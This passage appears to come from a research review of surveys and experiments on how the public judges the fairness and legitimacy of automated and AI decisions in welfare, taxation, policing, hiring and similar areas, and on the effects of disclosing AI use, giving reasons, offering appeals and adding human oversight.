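Self-reported knowledge is also unreliable. In the Netherlands, 57 percent said they knew that algorithms process personal data and understood how, but in focus groups, even people who thought they understood had only a general picture. Thirty-seven percent did not know about their right to human intervention when a computer makes an important decision. The same share said they had a right "not to be treated by a computer", which the researchers had made up. In Allegheny County, 56 percent said public algorithms had some or a high level of impact on them, seven times the share who said they knew of one.

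The Bertelsmann Stiftung surveyed people in Germany about algorithms in 2018 and 2022. Awareness of the uses it asked about in both years rose by more than ten percentage points on average, but the share of people who thought algorithms had a strong influence on their own lives rose only from 27 to 29 percent.

### Awareness and approval

The Bertelsmann Stiftung found that Germans are generally more willing to accept automated decisions in areas where they know that algorithms are in use. This may be because being told about algorithms makes people more accepting, because people who like technology read more about it, or because education affects both knowledge and acceptance. A survey that questions each person once can't separate these explanations.

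Other surveys suggest the opposite. Kaun, Larsson and Masso (2024), in *Automation scenarios*, analysed an October and November 2021 survey of 1,500 people in Estonia, 2,001 in Germany and 1,000 in Sweden. Between 15 and 17 percent of those invited took part. Respondents judged three systems: one that sorted job seekers into groups, one that scored the risk that a child would come to harm, and one that used facial recognition to pick out people for the police to stop. The researchers tested whether people who were more aware judged the systems differently, allowing for age, gender, education and other attitudes.

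People who were more aware were significantly more negative in three of the nine combinations of country and system: child welfare in Germany and Estonia, and policing in Sweden. There was no significant relationship in the other six.

These results do not contradict the German series, because Kaun and colleagues asked respondents how well they knew their rights over data used in automated decisions, not whether they knew that agencies made such decisions. People who know their rights may have learned them because they were already worried. Kaun said in a Södertörn University press release about an earlier article that people in the three countries were generally unaware of these rights.

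Kaun and colleagues also found that people with more trust in institutions such as parliament, the police and the courts tended to be more sceptical of the systems. This fits the prediction that people who think well of officials lose more when software replaces those officials, although the direction of cause and effect is again uncertain.

The British figures suggest that opinions can change without any change in awareness. Between the 2022 and 2024 rounds, the share of people concerned about AI in welfare eligibility rose from 44 to 59 percent, while awareness of it stayed low. The two samples differed in make-up, and the Ada Lovelace Institute treats the trend as indicative only. Still, only 18 percent had heard of the technology before, so at least 41 percent were worried about something they had just learned of from the questionnaire.

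The questionnaire in effect disclosed the algorithm to every respondent. Because there was no comparison group that hadn't been told, the survey cannot show how much the disclosure changed people's views.

### Benefit recipients and everyone else

General surveys mostly record the opinions of people a given program will never assess. In Sweden, 77 percent of respondents thought it appropriate for computers to make decisions about tax returns, which nearly all adults file, but only 28 percent thought so for income support, which few people ever claim. The second figure may not reflect how claimants would react.

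In *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025) tested how well general opinion represents claimants' views, using three studies with 3,249 participants in the US and the UK. In the first two, participants considered a series of AI programs that would decide a benefit application up to several weeks sooner than an official would, but usually with more wrongful rejections. They rated each program from 0 (definitely prefer an official) to 100 (definitely prefer the AI). The researchers randomly assigned people to answer either for themselves or as they thought the other group (claimants or non-claimants) would.

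| | US, February 2022 | UK, September 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 987, of whom 20% received benefits | 1,462, of whom 48% received Universal Credit |
| Recipients' own score compared with non-recipients' | 5.9 points lower | 5.7 points lower |
| Non-recipients' guess about recipients | 6.4 points too high | 4.2 points too high |
| Recipients' guess about non-recipients | 4.8 points too low | 0.9 points too low (not statistically significant) |
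| Payment for accurate guesses | None | £0.03 for each guess within 5 points |

On average, the American non-recipients assumed that recipients were about as willing as they were, and so overestimated recipients' willingness by about the difference between the two groups. The British non-recipients could earn money for accuracy, but their average estimate was only about a quarter of the way from their own willingness to that of recipients. Having claimed other benefits, knowing a recipient or expecting to claim soon made no detectable difference to their accuracy.

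In the third study, conducted in December 2024, 800 Americans chose between pairs of AI programs. Welfare recipients and non-recipients cared about wrongful rejections to a similar degree. Governments often present speed as the main advantage of AI in welfare, but recipients, who would wait less, gave it only about half as much weight as non-recipients did. Dong and colleagues suggest that recipients may have other priorities that non-recipients do not recognise.

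This makes average opinion a poor guide to what recipients want. If 20 percent of a population receives benefits and the gap is 5.9 points, the average lies 1.2 points from the non-recipients' view and 4.7 points from the recipients'. In the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025), Dong calls it "a dangerous assumption in policy-making" that average opinion represents everyone affected. Asking non-recipients to imagine being recipients does not solve the problem, because their guesses are biased towards their own views.

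The gap between the groups is small compared with the disagreement within them. When the AI was as fast and accurate as an official, British scores had a standard deviation of 28.7 points, about five times the average gap. If the scores in both groups follow a bell curve with that spread, some 42 percent of recipients are more willing to let AI decide than the average non-recipient. An agency could therefore be wrong to assume that recipients as a group reject AI. The study also did not include an AI that made fewer mistakes than officials, which might have appealed to recipients harmed by an official's error.

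Both groups said they would lose trust in the government if it adopted programs they disliked. Telling some British participants that a claimant could appeal to an official did not significantly change their preference. This is consistent with Tyler's finding that knowing where to complain had little to do with how fair people thought a procedure was. All participants knew that an AI program would decide, so the study did not measure the views of recipients who do not know. The researchers recruited everyone through Prolific, an online platform for paid research, so the sample excluded recipients who do not use the internet.

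## Experiments that compare human and algorithmic deciders

Experiments can show how much the description of a decision matters, because researchers give randomly chosen groups different accounts of the same decision. A survey that describes AI to every respondent can't show this. In most experiments on automated decisions, researchers tell some participants that an official decided and others that software did, so every participant is told who decided. The results show how people rate software compared with an official, but they are only indirect evidence about the effects of disclosure.

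### Changing a few words

Kern, Gerdon and colleagues (2022), in *Humans versus machines*, wrote a vignette about a German employment agency with a computer program for assigning support measures to job seekers. The opening was always the same, but the ending had three versions:

- An employee compares the job seeker with people who benefited from the support, and then decides.
- The program makes the comparison and recommends an answer, and an employee decides.
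- The program makes the comparison and decides.

Each participant reads a randomly assigned version, so the groups should not differ on average in what they think of employment agencies or computers. If one group rates the procedure as less fair, the wording is the cause.

Kern and colleagues also varied the setting (a bank, an employer, a prison or an employment agency), whether the decision helped or penalised someone, and whether it drew on information from the internet. In July 2021, about 3,930 members of a randomly recruited German panel each rated four of the resulting 42 vignettes, one for each setting, on a four-point scale. They considered a human decision based on a program's recommendation about as fair as a mainly human one, and both fairer than a decision by the program alone. They seem to have objected more to leaving people out of the decision than to using software.

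People may also assume details that the wording leaves out. Someone who reads that an employee decides may imagine an interview, or that the employee can make an exception. A low rating for software may therefore partly reflect the assumed lack of a hearing. This is not necessarily a flaw, since real applicants may make the same assumptions when they learn who decided.

### Public services and the EU budget

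Henning and Langenbach (2024) provide the clearest evidence on government decisions about individuals in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*. They recruited 4,250 people to match the German population in age, gender and education. Each participant read about an Afghan asylum seeker who wanted to move closer to his sister, a mother who wanted a bilingual daycare place, and a graduate applying for a master's course in psychology. Participants rated the fairness of the decision and of the applicant's treatment on seven-point scales, and the researchers averaged the ratings.

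Automated decisions scored 0.42 points lower than human ones. The gap was 0.51 points for daycare, 0.38 for the asylum seeker and 0.36 for the university. It was 0.58 when the letter gave no reasons and about 0.2 when the letter gave reasons specific to the applicant.

This design comes closer than most to comparing people who are told that a decision was automated with people who are not. The human version resembled an ordinary official letter, with an official's signature showing that a person had decided. The automated version had no signature and began by stating that the decision was entirely automated. The comparison is imperfect because someone who gets an unsigned letter with no statement about automation would have neither clue.

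Henning and Langenbach also cite an earlier experiment by Hermstrüwer and Langenbach on policing, school admissions and refugee placement, which found that more human oversight can make automated decisions seem fairer. This agrees with the German panel's preference for having a human make the final decision.

Starke and Lünich, in *Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making*, studied a policy decision rather than a decision about a person. In April 2019, 572 members of a German volunteer panel read about 250 words on how the EU distributes its annual budget, with a pie chart of the result. Only the last paragraph varied, which attributed the budget to EU politicians, to an AI system alone, or to politicians who passed an AI system's suggestion.

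The researchers measured input legitimacy with questions such as whether people like the respondent could influence the process. On a five-point scale, the AI system alone scored about 0.49 points lower than politicians, and the mixed procedure about 0.26 points lower. They measured throughput legitimacy by asking whether the process seemed fair, satisfactory and appropriate. The AI system alone scored 0.35 points lower than politicians on this measure, while the mixed procedure did not differ significantly from them. The effects of using AI alone were fairly small, with correlations between the decider and the rating of 0.25 for input legitimacy and 0.15 for throughput legitimacy.

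Respondents were also less willing to accept the AI system's budget (by 0.35 points) and less confident that it would achieve goals such as protecting the environment (3.15 against 3.37), even though it was the same budget. Learning who had decided changed their opinion of the result, which counts against the view that people care only about the result.

The comparison was slightly uneven, though, because respondents knew that politicians already set the budget and that the AI procedures were hypothetical, so some may have been reacting to novelty. Dividing a budget also means choosing between political priorities, and people who reject AI for that may still accept it for a tax return. The politicians' procedure also scored low on input legitimacy, at 1.90 out of 5.

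### Bias and trust in officials

Some people may trust software more than officials because they think officials are prejudiced. Decuypere and Van de Vijver (2023), in *Survey experiment*, tested this with tax audits. Respondents imagined a tax administration picking 100 people for fraud checks, with its auditors choosing 80, 50 or 20 of them and an AI system choosing the rest. In the larger of two studies, with 2,366 respondents, the rating for freedom from bias rose from 4.42 to 4.63 to 4.82 on a seven-point scale as the AI system's share grew, an increase of about 0.33 standard deviations. The rating for consistency rose from 4.36 to 4.64, or about 0.23 standard deviations.

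The same respondents did not consider the procedure fairer overall when AI chose more of the people. This may be because freedom from bias and consistency add little to overall fairness judgments. They had the lowest weights in Tyler's Chicago survey (0.07 and 0.04). If those weights applied to tax audits, the two increases together would raise overall fairness by about 0.03 standard deviations, too little for a study of this size to detect. Other qualities, such as the effort to be fair, may also have seemed worse to respondents as AI chose more of the people.

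Giving AI a larger role improved ratings for freedom from bias, but less so among people who trusted the tax authorities more. This fits the idea that people who expect unfair treatment from officials have the most to gain from software.

Miller and Keiser tested whether the race of police officers affects people's preference for automated enforcement. According to Université Laval's *Bureaucratie représentative et attitudes envers la prise de décision automatisée*, in December 2019 they showed 394 Americans a fictional news story about a local government considering whether to post a police officer or install a red-light camera at a dangerous junction. Half the stories included a photograph of two Black officers, and the other half included one of two White officers. Among Black respondents, 43 percent preferred the camera after seeing Black officers and 59 percent after seeing White officers.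 White respondents' answers did not differ significantly between the photographs.

The reasons people gave suggest that they considered the encounter with the police as well as the fine. Among Black respondents who saw White officers, 36 percent ranked the likelihood of a search, which a camera can't conduct, among their two most important considerations in judging fairness, compared with 16 percent of those who saw Black officers.

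Everyone in this experiment compared a human with a machine, and only the human's race varied. The experiment therefore shows that people's opinion of automation depends on which official they think it would replace. The size of the effect is very uncertain, because only 116 respondents were Black. If half of them saw each photograph, the 16-point difference has a margin of error of about 18 points, although Université Laval calls it statistically significant. A red-light camera also differs from a program that scores people's risk, because it applies one simple rule that every driver knows.

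### Dignity and generalisation

Ratings show that people object to decisions made by software, but not why they object. In *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018) asked 19 people in a British city to think aloud as they read about automated decisions. In the cases they read, a computer refused someone a loan, a promotion or cheap car insurance, took a passenger off an overbooked flight, or froze a bank account.

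Many participants first remarked on the indignity of automated decisions. One said sarcastically that an automatic rejection for promotion "really makes you feel like a valued employee", and another complained that there was "no sense of negotiation". These remarks match the prediction that people will feel the lack of a hearing and a sign of respect.

Participants also objected to generalisation, or judging one person by what happened to similar people. They said an applicant might differ from past customers in ways the data did not record. Some accepted it, however. One understood why a young man could not get cheap insurance, since young men have more accidents. Another was more comfortable with predictions from a person's own past behaviour, and thought existing debts justified refusing a loan.

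The two objections apply to different systems. A program that checks whether an income is below a legal limit may seem cold, but it does not compare the applicant with strangers, whereas a human underwriter who uses accident statistics does. A notice that mentions only software would not tell an applicant whether the software had compared her with strangers.

Binns and colleagues included no human decisions, so their interviews can't show whether participants would have objected less to the same refusal from a bank clerk. *The Human Must Remain the Central Focus* analysed a much larger set of answers, 3,697 written explanations of fairness ratings, and sorted them into four themes: human elements in decision-making, shortcomings of the data, the social impact of AI, and properties of AI.

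### Benefits and warnings

If more people learn that government agencies use AI, they will also hear arguments about it. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, tested such arguments on an online sample of British adults, balanced by age, sex and political affiliation. They analysed answers from 1,198 people. Each person read three texts in random order, one each on tax returns, welfare applications and risk assessment for bail decisions.

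For each topic, respondents read one of five randomly assigned texts. One described human officials, and another described AI and its benefits. The other three repeated the benefits and added a warning, either that the state could no longer manage without the AI (dependency), that people could hardly challenge its decisions (contestability), or that nobody could see how it decided (assessability). After each text, respondents rated their trust in government and their sense of lost control on seven-point scales, and said whether the state should use more or less AI.

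Trust in government averaged 3.21 among those who read about human officials and 3.71 among those who read about AI's benefits, but the text about benefits also increased the sense of lost control. Each of the warnings lowered trust below 3.21 and increased the sense of lost control much more than the text about benefits did.

| Text | Sense of lost control (1–7) | Difference from human officials |
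|---|---|---|
| Human officials | 4.14 | – |
| AI and its benefits | 4.50 | +0.36 |
| Benefits and dependency warning | 5.43 | +1.29 |
| Benefits and contestability warning | 5.36 | +1.22 |
| Benefits and assessability warning | 5.43 | +1.29 |

With the dependency warning, 81.6 percent of respondents scored above the midpoint for lost control, compared with 45.4 percent for human officials. Under the three warnings, between 65.6 and 70.5 percent wanted less AI. In a pre-test with 301 people, those who read the contestability warning were also 0.9 points less likely to believe they could effectively challenge an unfair decision by the state.

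Wuttke and colleagues conclude that government use of AI could lead to a "failure by success", in which faster services raise trust at first, but people notice the drawbacks as use spreads, and trust falls below its starting level. They draw on principal-agent theory, which concerns the difficulty of controlling someone who has been given a task to do on another's behalf, and treat the public as the ultimate principal and the AI system as the agent.

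The experiment does not isolate the effect of learning that an agency uses AI, because every text about AI also included arguments for it. In the welfare version, respondents in one group read that officials often took four to six weeks to process applications and sometimes decided inconsistently. The other group read that AI took days, removed human bias and saved money for benefit payments. The rise in trust could come from the promise of a better service, whether officials or AI provide it. One of the two trust questions asked whether the government makes "quick and good decisions", just after the AI group had read that decisions took days instead of weeks.

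The warnings were also strongly worded. The contestability text about taxes described an "anonymous machine" and a "dehumanised bureaucratic apparatus". Respondents then said how far they agreed that "anonymous forces" made decisions that affected their lives. Some may have been repeating what they had read. They were also imagining a country that worked as described, so a high score does not necessarily mean they felt less in control of their lives in Britain.

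The 0.36-point increase in the sense of lost control is more informative because the text was entirely favourable, so negative wording is unlikely to explain it. But the increase doesn't measure the effect of awareness alone, which could be larger if the benefits reassured people, or smaller if the detailed description made the AI seem more powerful than a short notice would.

### Why the results differ

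The studies in the systematic review *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* differ on whether humans or algorithms seem fairer, even for similar decisions. The table lists some of these studies.

| What people judged | Who seemed fairer |
|---|---|
| University admissions | Algorithm |
| Criminal justice (two studies) | Human |
| High-impact decisions in health and justice | Algorithm |
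| Hiring and other decisions about work | Human in some studies, no difference in another |
| Tasks that seem to need mechanical skills | No difference |
| Tasks that seem to need human skills | Human |
| Simple tasks | Algorithm |
| Complex tasks | Human, or a human and an algorithm together |

Preferences between human and algorithmic deciders depend partly on the task. People who preferred human deciders mainly thought that algorithms ignore context and information that is hard to put into numbers. For simple tasks, they were more worried that a human would be subjective or biased. In one experiment in Germany and the United States, people rated algorithms higher on consistency and humans higher on personal treatment, so asking about only one of these would have made one decider look clearly better.

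The task doesn't explain all of the differences between studies. For university admissions, the study in the table found that the algorithm seemed fairer, while Henning and Langenbach found the opposite. Henning and Langenbach's respondents came from the general population and judged one particular applicant's case. How researchers put the question may also matter. In one survey in the review, 54 percent said AI would make a fairer decision and 33 percent said a human would, but the question did not mention any particular decision. People find it easier to think of computers as impartial in general than when they read about a specific case, such as a mother who needs daycare.

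Human involvement usually makes software more acceptable, but how much varies by study. In Kern and colleagues' study, having a human make the final decision closed the gap. In a hiring study in the review, human oversight improved ratings of the algorithm, but they remained below those of a purely human decision. Starke and Lünich's mixed procedure matched politicians on fairness but not on people's chance to take part, perhaps because adding politicians to an algorithm does not give citizens any more say. Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, found that the human decision-maker's profile also matters. It affected how able and honest people thought that person was, which in turn affected how fair the decision seemed. The effect of a notice that "a member of staff reviewed your case" could therefore depend on what people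 know about the staff.

The tax and red-light camera experiments suggest that people's prior trust in officials matters in a similar way. A population average can hide this. Suppose disclosure lowers trust by 0.5 points among the 70 percent of people who think well of officials and raises it by 0.8 points among the other 30 percent. The average falls by only 0.11 points, even though trust changes by at least 0.5 points in both groups.

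An unfavourable outcome can reverse the usual preference for human deciders. *For Me or Against Me?* (Choi and Chao, 2024) reports six experiments, mostly about decisions at work, with 2,794 participants. In one, business students imagined being interns in a dispute that either a human resources manager or an AI system would settle. Across the experiments, people who received an unfavourable decision considered the AI fairer than the human and reacted less negatively to its decision. They seemed to think that AI has no emotions, so it could not have decided out of dislike. Reminding them that AI can be biased reduced its advantage.

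This conflicts with the idea that a rejection by a computer is especially insulting. It also seems to conflict with Henning and Langenbach's results, since their respondents preferred the human decision even though the mother in the study did not get a daycare place. One possible reason for the difference is that a manager knows the people in a dispute and may have a favourite, while a daycare official has probably never met the applicant. Another is that Choi and Chao's participants imagined losing something themselves, while Henning and Langenbach's participants judged a stranger's loss. Neither experiment tests these explanations against each other.

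The advantage for AI is also not typical of research on workplaces. In *A meta-analysis on reactions to algorithmic decision-making in human resource management*, Moritz, Pomrehn and colleagues combined 53 studies with 24,578 participants and found that algorithmic decisions were associated with lower ratings of fairness and trust, and with worse opinions of the organisation. Choi and Chao's finding could still hold, because reactions can be negative overall but positive among people who receive an unfavourable decision. But employers shouldn't expect rejected applicants to respond better because a computer has no feelings.

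The studies come from a narrow range of countries. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, a review published in 2022, covered 58 studies. Of the 39 in an early version, 23 took place only in the United States, five in the UK, the Netherlands or Germany, and one each in South Korea and China. The rest covered several countries or did not name one. People elsewhere might react differently. Those who have to bribe officials, for example, might be more pleased to learn that a program decides.

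### Imagined decisions and attentive readers

Most respondents in these experiments judge what happened to someone else, such as an asylum seeker or an imaginary borrower, and few have been in that position themselves. In one of Binns and colleagues' online studies, 25 percent of participants had ever applied for a loan and 2 percent had lost a seat on an overbooked flight. People who are not affected by a decision can misjudge how affected people feel, as Dong and colleagues found when they asked people who did not receive benefits to guess the preferences of those who did.

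Asking people to imagine themselves in the situation only partly solves this, because they lose no money and can't be sure how they would behave. The review includes studies in which students who thought an admissions algorithm unfair were more inclined to protest, and job applicants who felt badly treated by an algorithm were more likely to consider suing. These studies measured intentions, and in a real case people would also need to find out where to appeal and have time to do it. Experiments in which participants win or lose something are better evidence of behaviour, but there are fewer of them.

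The experiments also ensure that people notice who decided. Wuttke and colleagues made participants stay on each text for at least 30 seconds. In their first experiment, Choi and Chao excluded 66 of 243 students for not following the instructions or failing to recall facts such as who had made the decision. This is sensible for studying how people react to AI, but it exaggerates the likely effect of a notice, because many people who get a long letter from a bank will look for the answer and ignore the paragraph about automated processing. If disclosure lowers fairness ratings by 0.4 points among people who notice it, and a quarter of recipients do, the average falls by 0.1.

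These experiments tell every participant who decided, which is their most serious problem for the study of awareness. If some people already suspect software, the gap between human and automated decisions overstates the effect of disclosure. In the Dutch survey, 36 percent suspected that an algorithm was the reason a housing applicant never got to a viewing. If the other 64 percent all assumed that an official was responsible, and Henning and Langenbach's gap of 0.58 points for letters without reasons applied to them, disclosure would lower the average fairness rating by about 0.37 points. But some of that 64 percent may never have thought about who decided, and these experiments include no such group.

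## Experiments on disclosure, reasons and appeal

A refusal letter can tell an applicant that software made the decision, why it refused her, and how to appeal. Each of these could affect her view of the decision differently. Some experiments vary them separately, which helps to show which matters most. In many of these experiments, though, every participant already knows that software decided.

### The value of an appeal

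For *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?*, Martin and Waldman (2022) ran nine online surveys of Americans about companies' decisions. Between 384 and 538 people took each survey, and each person rated 20 to 30 short descriptions. In eight surveys, a computer program decided which advertisements or songs someone got, whether a platform removed a video, who got a job, or which insurance claims a company paid. Respondents moved a slider between −100 and +100 to show how much they agreed with the statement "This decision is legitimate."

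The ninth survey described decisions made by humans, which averaged −17.11. Programs averaged −20.65 in the survey with the most similar descriptions, so the gap between humans and algorithms was small.

Some descriptions also gave the result, a factor that had influenced the decision, or one of five safeguards:

- The company tells people that a computer program made the decision.
- People can appeal to a review board.
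- An outside firm checks for bias every year.
- A professional oversees the decisions.
- The company has assessed the program's impact.

In the survey that varied only the type of decision and its result, a bad result lowered the rating by 43.90 points. Ratings fell further for trivial decisions about advertisements and music (from 50.21 to −9.31) than for important ones about hiring and insurance (from 23.19 to −3.49). Martin and Waldman suggest that people expect a program to get easy decisions right and penalise it when it does not. People may also have disliked programs making important decisions even when the result was good, which left less room for the rating to fall.

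An appeal made less difference. Respondents rated it 4.54 points above notice in a survey that did not state the decision's result, and 8.33 points above notice in one that did. In the second survey, a bad result lowered ratings by 27.43 points, so replacing notice with an appeal offset less than a third of that drop.

Two other surveys found no detectable difference in ratings between an appeal and notice (1.10 and 1.65 points). Their descriptions also named a factor behind the decision: the person's online activity, the day of the week, or the person's race. Using race instead of online activity lowered ratings by about 40 points in one survey and 44 in the other. People may see little value in an appeal if the company should never have used the factor.

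Being able to appeal mainly helped when the result was bad. Decisions with a bad result averaged 17.89 when the person could appeal, compared with −4.07 in a separate survey that mentioned no safeguard. For good results, the averages were 35.83 and 33.23. This may explain why an appeal made no significant difference to the British participants in Dong and colleagues' study. They were choosing between a program and an official before any decision was made, so none of them had received a bad result. The pattern also fits Brockner and Wiesenfeld's finding that procedures matter more after a bad result.

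The descriptions did not say how often the review board changed a decision. An appeal process that almost never changed decisions could therefore have received the same rating as one that often did.

### Notice compared with no notice

Martin and Waldman conclude that notice either has no effect on perceived legitimacy or lowers it. Their regressions cannot show this because they use notice as the baseline. People rated a decision with an appeal 4.54 points higher than one with notice, but this does not show whether notice is better than no safeguard at all.

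The separate surveys allow a rough comparison, because each of the four surveys with safeguards has a counterpart with similar descriptions but no safeguards. The average for each survey with safeguards covers all five of them, so the average for notice alone has to be estimated. In the survey that gave neither results nor factors, for example, the overall average was 18.58. If the five safeguards appeared equally often, the average for notice was 2.3 points higher, or about 20.9. The table gives estimates made the same way for all four pairs.

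| What else the descriptions included | Average with no safeguard | Estimated average with notice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 25.5 | 20.9 | −4.6 |
| The result | 14.1 | 18.0 | +3.9 |
| A factor behind the decision | −14.1 | −11.0 | +3.1 |
| The result and a factor | −20.7 | −10.3 | +10.4 |

Notice did worse than no safeguard in one pair and better in three. Martin and Waldman ran the surveys over four months with different respondents, so differences of three to five points could easily come from the samples. The difference of 10.4 points is harder to explain that way, but it may have little to do with notice. The five safeguards in that survey scored within about four points of one another, so respondents may have welcomed any sign of care from a company that had based a decision on race or the day of the week.

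Even a cleaner comparison would not measure the effect of awareness, because every description began by stating that a computer program decides. The descriptions that mentioned notice added only that the company tells other people about the program, so their ratings measure how much respondents who already knew about it approved of the company's openness.

### Notice and oversight in government

In *Governing algorithmic decisions* (2022), Waldman and Martin asked similar questions about government, this time comparing notice with no notice in the same survey. They asked 294 Americans to rate programs that decided which potholes a city repairs, how a state divides school funds, where police patrol, which health services patients get under the public insurance schemes Medicare and Medicaid, and which prisoners get parole. Each description included an error rate between 10 and 50 percent and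 a final statement that the organisation tells citizens about the program, employs a professional to oversee the decisions, or does neither.

| Who decided, and with what safeguard | Average rating (−100 to +100) |
|---|---|
| Program, with a professional overseeing it | 8.94 |
| Program, with notice to citizens | −3.86 |
| Program, with neither | −26.39 |
| Human officials (rated by 305 other people) | −8.72 |

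Compared with the version with notice, and controlling for the other details in the regression, the version with neither safeguard scored 23.02 points lower and the version with oversight scored 11.08 points higher.

The 23-point gap does not prove that notice increases legitimacy, because the version with neither safeguard told respondents that the organisation "does not notify citizens or provide oversight over the decision." An ordinary refusal letter contains no such admission. The low rating therefore combines disapproval of secrecy with disapproval of the lack of oversight, among people who know about both. It is a better guide to how people would react to a journalist exposing a secret program than to an agency starting to send notices.

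Oversight raised ratings most for parole, where it scored 18.98 points above notice, and made no significant difference for potholes (2.34 points). In the surveys about companies, oversight scored no higher than notice, and in one it scored 6.49 points lower. Few people would want a professional to oversee the choice of songs for a playlist, so the type of decision may partly explain these results.

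Across all five kinds of decision, oversight raised a program's score about as much as cutting its error rate by ten percentage points, since each ten-point increase in errors lowered the score by 10.80 points. On average, a program that was wrong 30 percent of the time but had an overseer would therefore score about as well as one that was wrong 20 percent of the time and only gave notice. But the error rate in each description was the same whether or not there was an overseer, so oversight made the program seem more legitimate without making it more accurate, which is the kind of reassurance MacCoun warned about.

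### Programs that officials cannot explain

Some people who learn that a decision was made by software will ask how it works, and the agency may be unable to tell them. Schiff, Schiff and Pierson (2021), in *Assessing public value failure in government adoption of artificial intelligence*, tested how people react to this. In June 2019 they gave 1,460 American adults a description of a program that predicts either whether a child is at risk of abuse or whether a defendant will fail to appear for trial. A control group read only about the program. Other groups also read that it was biased, that it was opaque, or that it made the service less responsive by reducing human contact.

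Schiff and colleagues report in summary that opacity lowered people's evaluations of government by about a quarter of a standard deviation, and bias by about a third. Their detailed results for opacity are slightly smaller, from 0.16 standard deviations for trust in the program's decisions to 0.21 for feelings about its use. On a scale from −10 to 10, opacity lowered these evaluations and expected service quality by 0.8 to 1.1 points, and bias lowered them by 1.3 to 1.6 points. The effects did not differ significantly between child welfare and the courts, or between liberals and conservatives.

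The opacity described to respondents was extreme, because even the officials who relied on the program did not understand its recommendations and so could not explain them. SCHUFA, by contrast, knew how it had scored OQ and could have explained the score, but chose to withhold the details. Respondents may also have thought it incompetent to act on advice that nobody in the office could check. The result therefore does not show how much trust an agency loses when it understands its program but gives no explanation.

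The experiment also does not show how much trust an agency loses by disclosing the program, because the control group knew about it too. It does suggest that disclosure could reduce trust if people then learn that nobody can explain the decision.

The loss of human responsiveness had the smallest effects, and its effect on trust was not statistically significant. This is surprising if people mainly resent losing the chance to be heard. But respondents were reading about other people's cases, and a parent under investigation might care much more about speaking to someone.

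### Reasons that fit the case

Good reasons can offset much of the unfairness people see in automated decisions. The letters in Henning and Langenbach's experiment, some signed by an official and some automated, gave different kinds of reasons. The table describes the versions sent to the mother who wanted a bilingual daycare place. Its last two columns show how much each kind of reason raised fairness ratings on a seven-point scale, compared with no reason, across all three cases.

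| Kind of reason | What the daycare letter told the mother | Gain when an official decided | Gain when software decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | The authority follows the applicable regulations | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| General rule | Places depend on capacity at the centres she chose | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| What would have changed the result | The rule, and that she might have got a place if she had considered centres further away | 0.74 | 1.10 |
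| Cause of the result | The rule, and that the centres she chose have no free places | 0.82 | 1.22 |

The two kinds of individual reason raised ratings more for software than for officials, which narrowed the gap between them. In the university case, the gap nearly disappeared, falling to 0.06 or 0.08 points depending on the kind of reason. In the asylum case, it was 0.18 or 0.22 points and no longer statistically significant. A gap of that size could still be real, since a gap of 0.21 points was significant when Henning and Langenbach combined the three cases. In the daycare case, the gap fell from 0.63 points without reasons to 0.26 or 0.36 points with them, and remained significant.

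In these figures, giving reasons had a larger effect than disclosing the software. Without reasons, the automated letter scored 0.58 points below the official's letter. Explaining the cause of the result raised the automated letter's score by 1.22 points, to about 0.64 points above an official's letter without reasons. An agency that replaced unexplained human decisions with well-explained automated ones might therefore seem fairer, even though it disclosed the software.

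Even empty reasons, which contained no information about the applicant's case, raised fairness ratings. In the university case, they raised ratings of an official's decision about as much as individual reasons did. But the type of reason mattered more when software decided. Across the three cases, individual reasons raised ratings of automated decisions by at least 0.8 points more than empty reasons did, compared with 0.35 to 0.43 points more for officials' decisions.

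The content of a reason matters too. In the daycare case, the letter suggesting centres further away scored 0.40 points lower than the letter explaining that the chosen centres were full. The suggestion may have seemed to blame the mother for wanting daycare within walking distance.

All the individual reasons in this experiment were respectable, but in Martin and Waldman's surveys, learning that a company had used race lowered ratings far more than an appeal raised them. Because a discriminatory decision is less legitimate, an honest explanation of it should make it seem less legitimate too.

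Telling people that a program is fair does not explain its decision. The University of Kansas' *Job applicants suspicious of AI, so less said the better, research shows* describes a hiring experiment that the communication researchers Cameron Piercy and Rebecca Baumler ran with nearly 250 people. They concluded that employers should not try to convince applicants that AI is unbiased, because applicants will not believe it and may resent it. An applicant cannot check this assurance against her own case, whereas a mother told that a daycare centre is full can phone the centre and ask.

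### Comparing people who know with people who do not

The closest evidence on the effect of disclosure comes from research on people who use AI in their work. In 2025 Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona published 13 experiments, with more than 5,000 participants, comparing trust in people or firms that disclosed using AI with trust in those that did not. Ober (2025) reports in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* that disclosure lowered trust in every experiment. Students trusted a professor 16 percent less after learning that the professor had used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18 percent less when advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20 percent less.

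Trust fell even when people softened the disclosure by saying that they had used AI only for proofreading or that a human had reviewed its output. It also fell among participants who knew AI well and used it often, so unfamiliarity with AI does not fully explain the effect.

The grading experiment is the most relevant to automated decisions because a grade is a decision about a student. Designing an advertisement or a logo is different because the client is paying for somebody's skill.

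In *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), Schilke and Reimann propose an explanation for why people lose trust in someone who discloses using AI. Disclosure makes that person's way of working seem unusual, which leads others to ask whether the person is committed to the job and whether the work reflects the person's own judgment. Doubts about either reduce trust.

To see whether people have these concerns, Schilke and Reimann asked 130 Americans to imagine that an acquaintance, a human resources manager, had said she used ChatGPT to screen job applicants. Seventy-six thought this was somehow inappropriate and explained why. Some thought the manager was "taking the easy route", while others worried that she would not see the real person behind an application. The second concern resembles the complaints about dignity that Binns and colleagues heard.

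These answers are weak evidence for the mechanism because the questions partly suggested them. One question defined moral legitimacy as whether someone's actions are "the right things to do and sincere", so people could be expected to write about sincerity. The 54 participants who saw no problem did not answer these questions.

An experiment compared people who read about someone disclosing AI use with people who read no disclosure. Those who read the disclosure trusted the person less, and rated the work as less typical and the person as less committed and less authentic. A replication found the same pattern. This is good evidence that disclosure lowers trust in such situations, but weaker evidence that the lower ratings caused the loss of trust. People may lose trust in a colleague first and then judge the colleague to be lazy or insincere.

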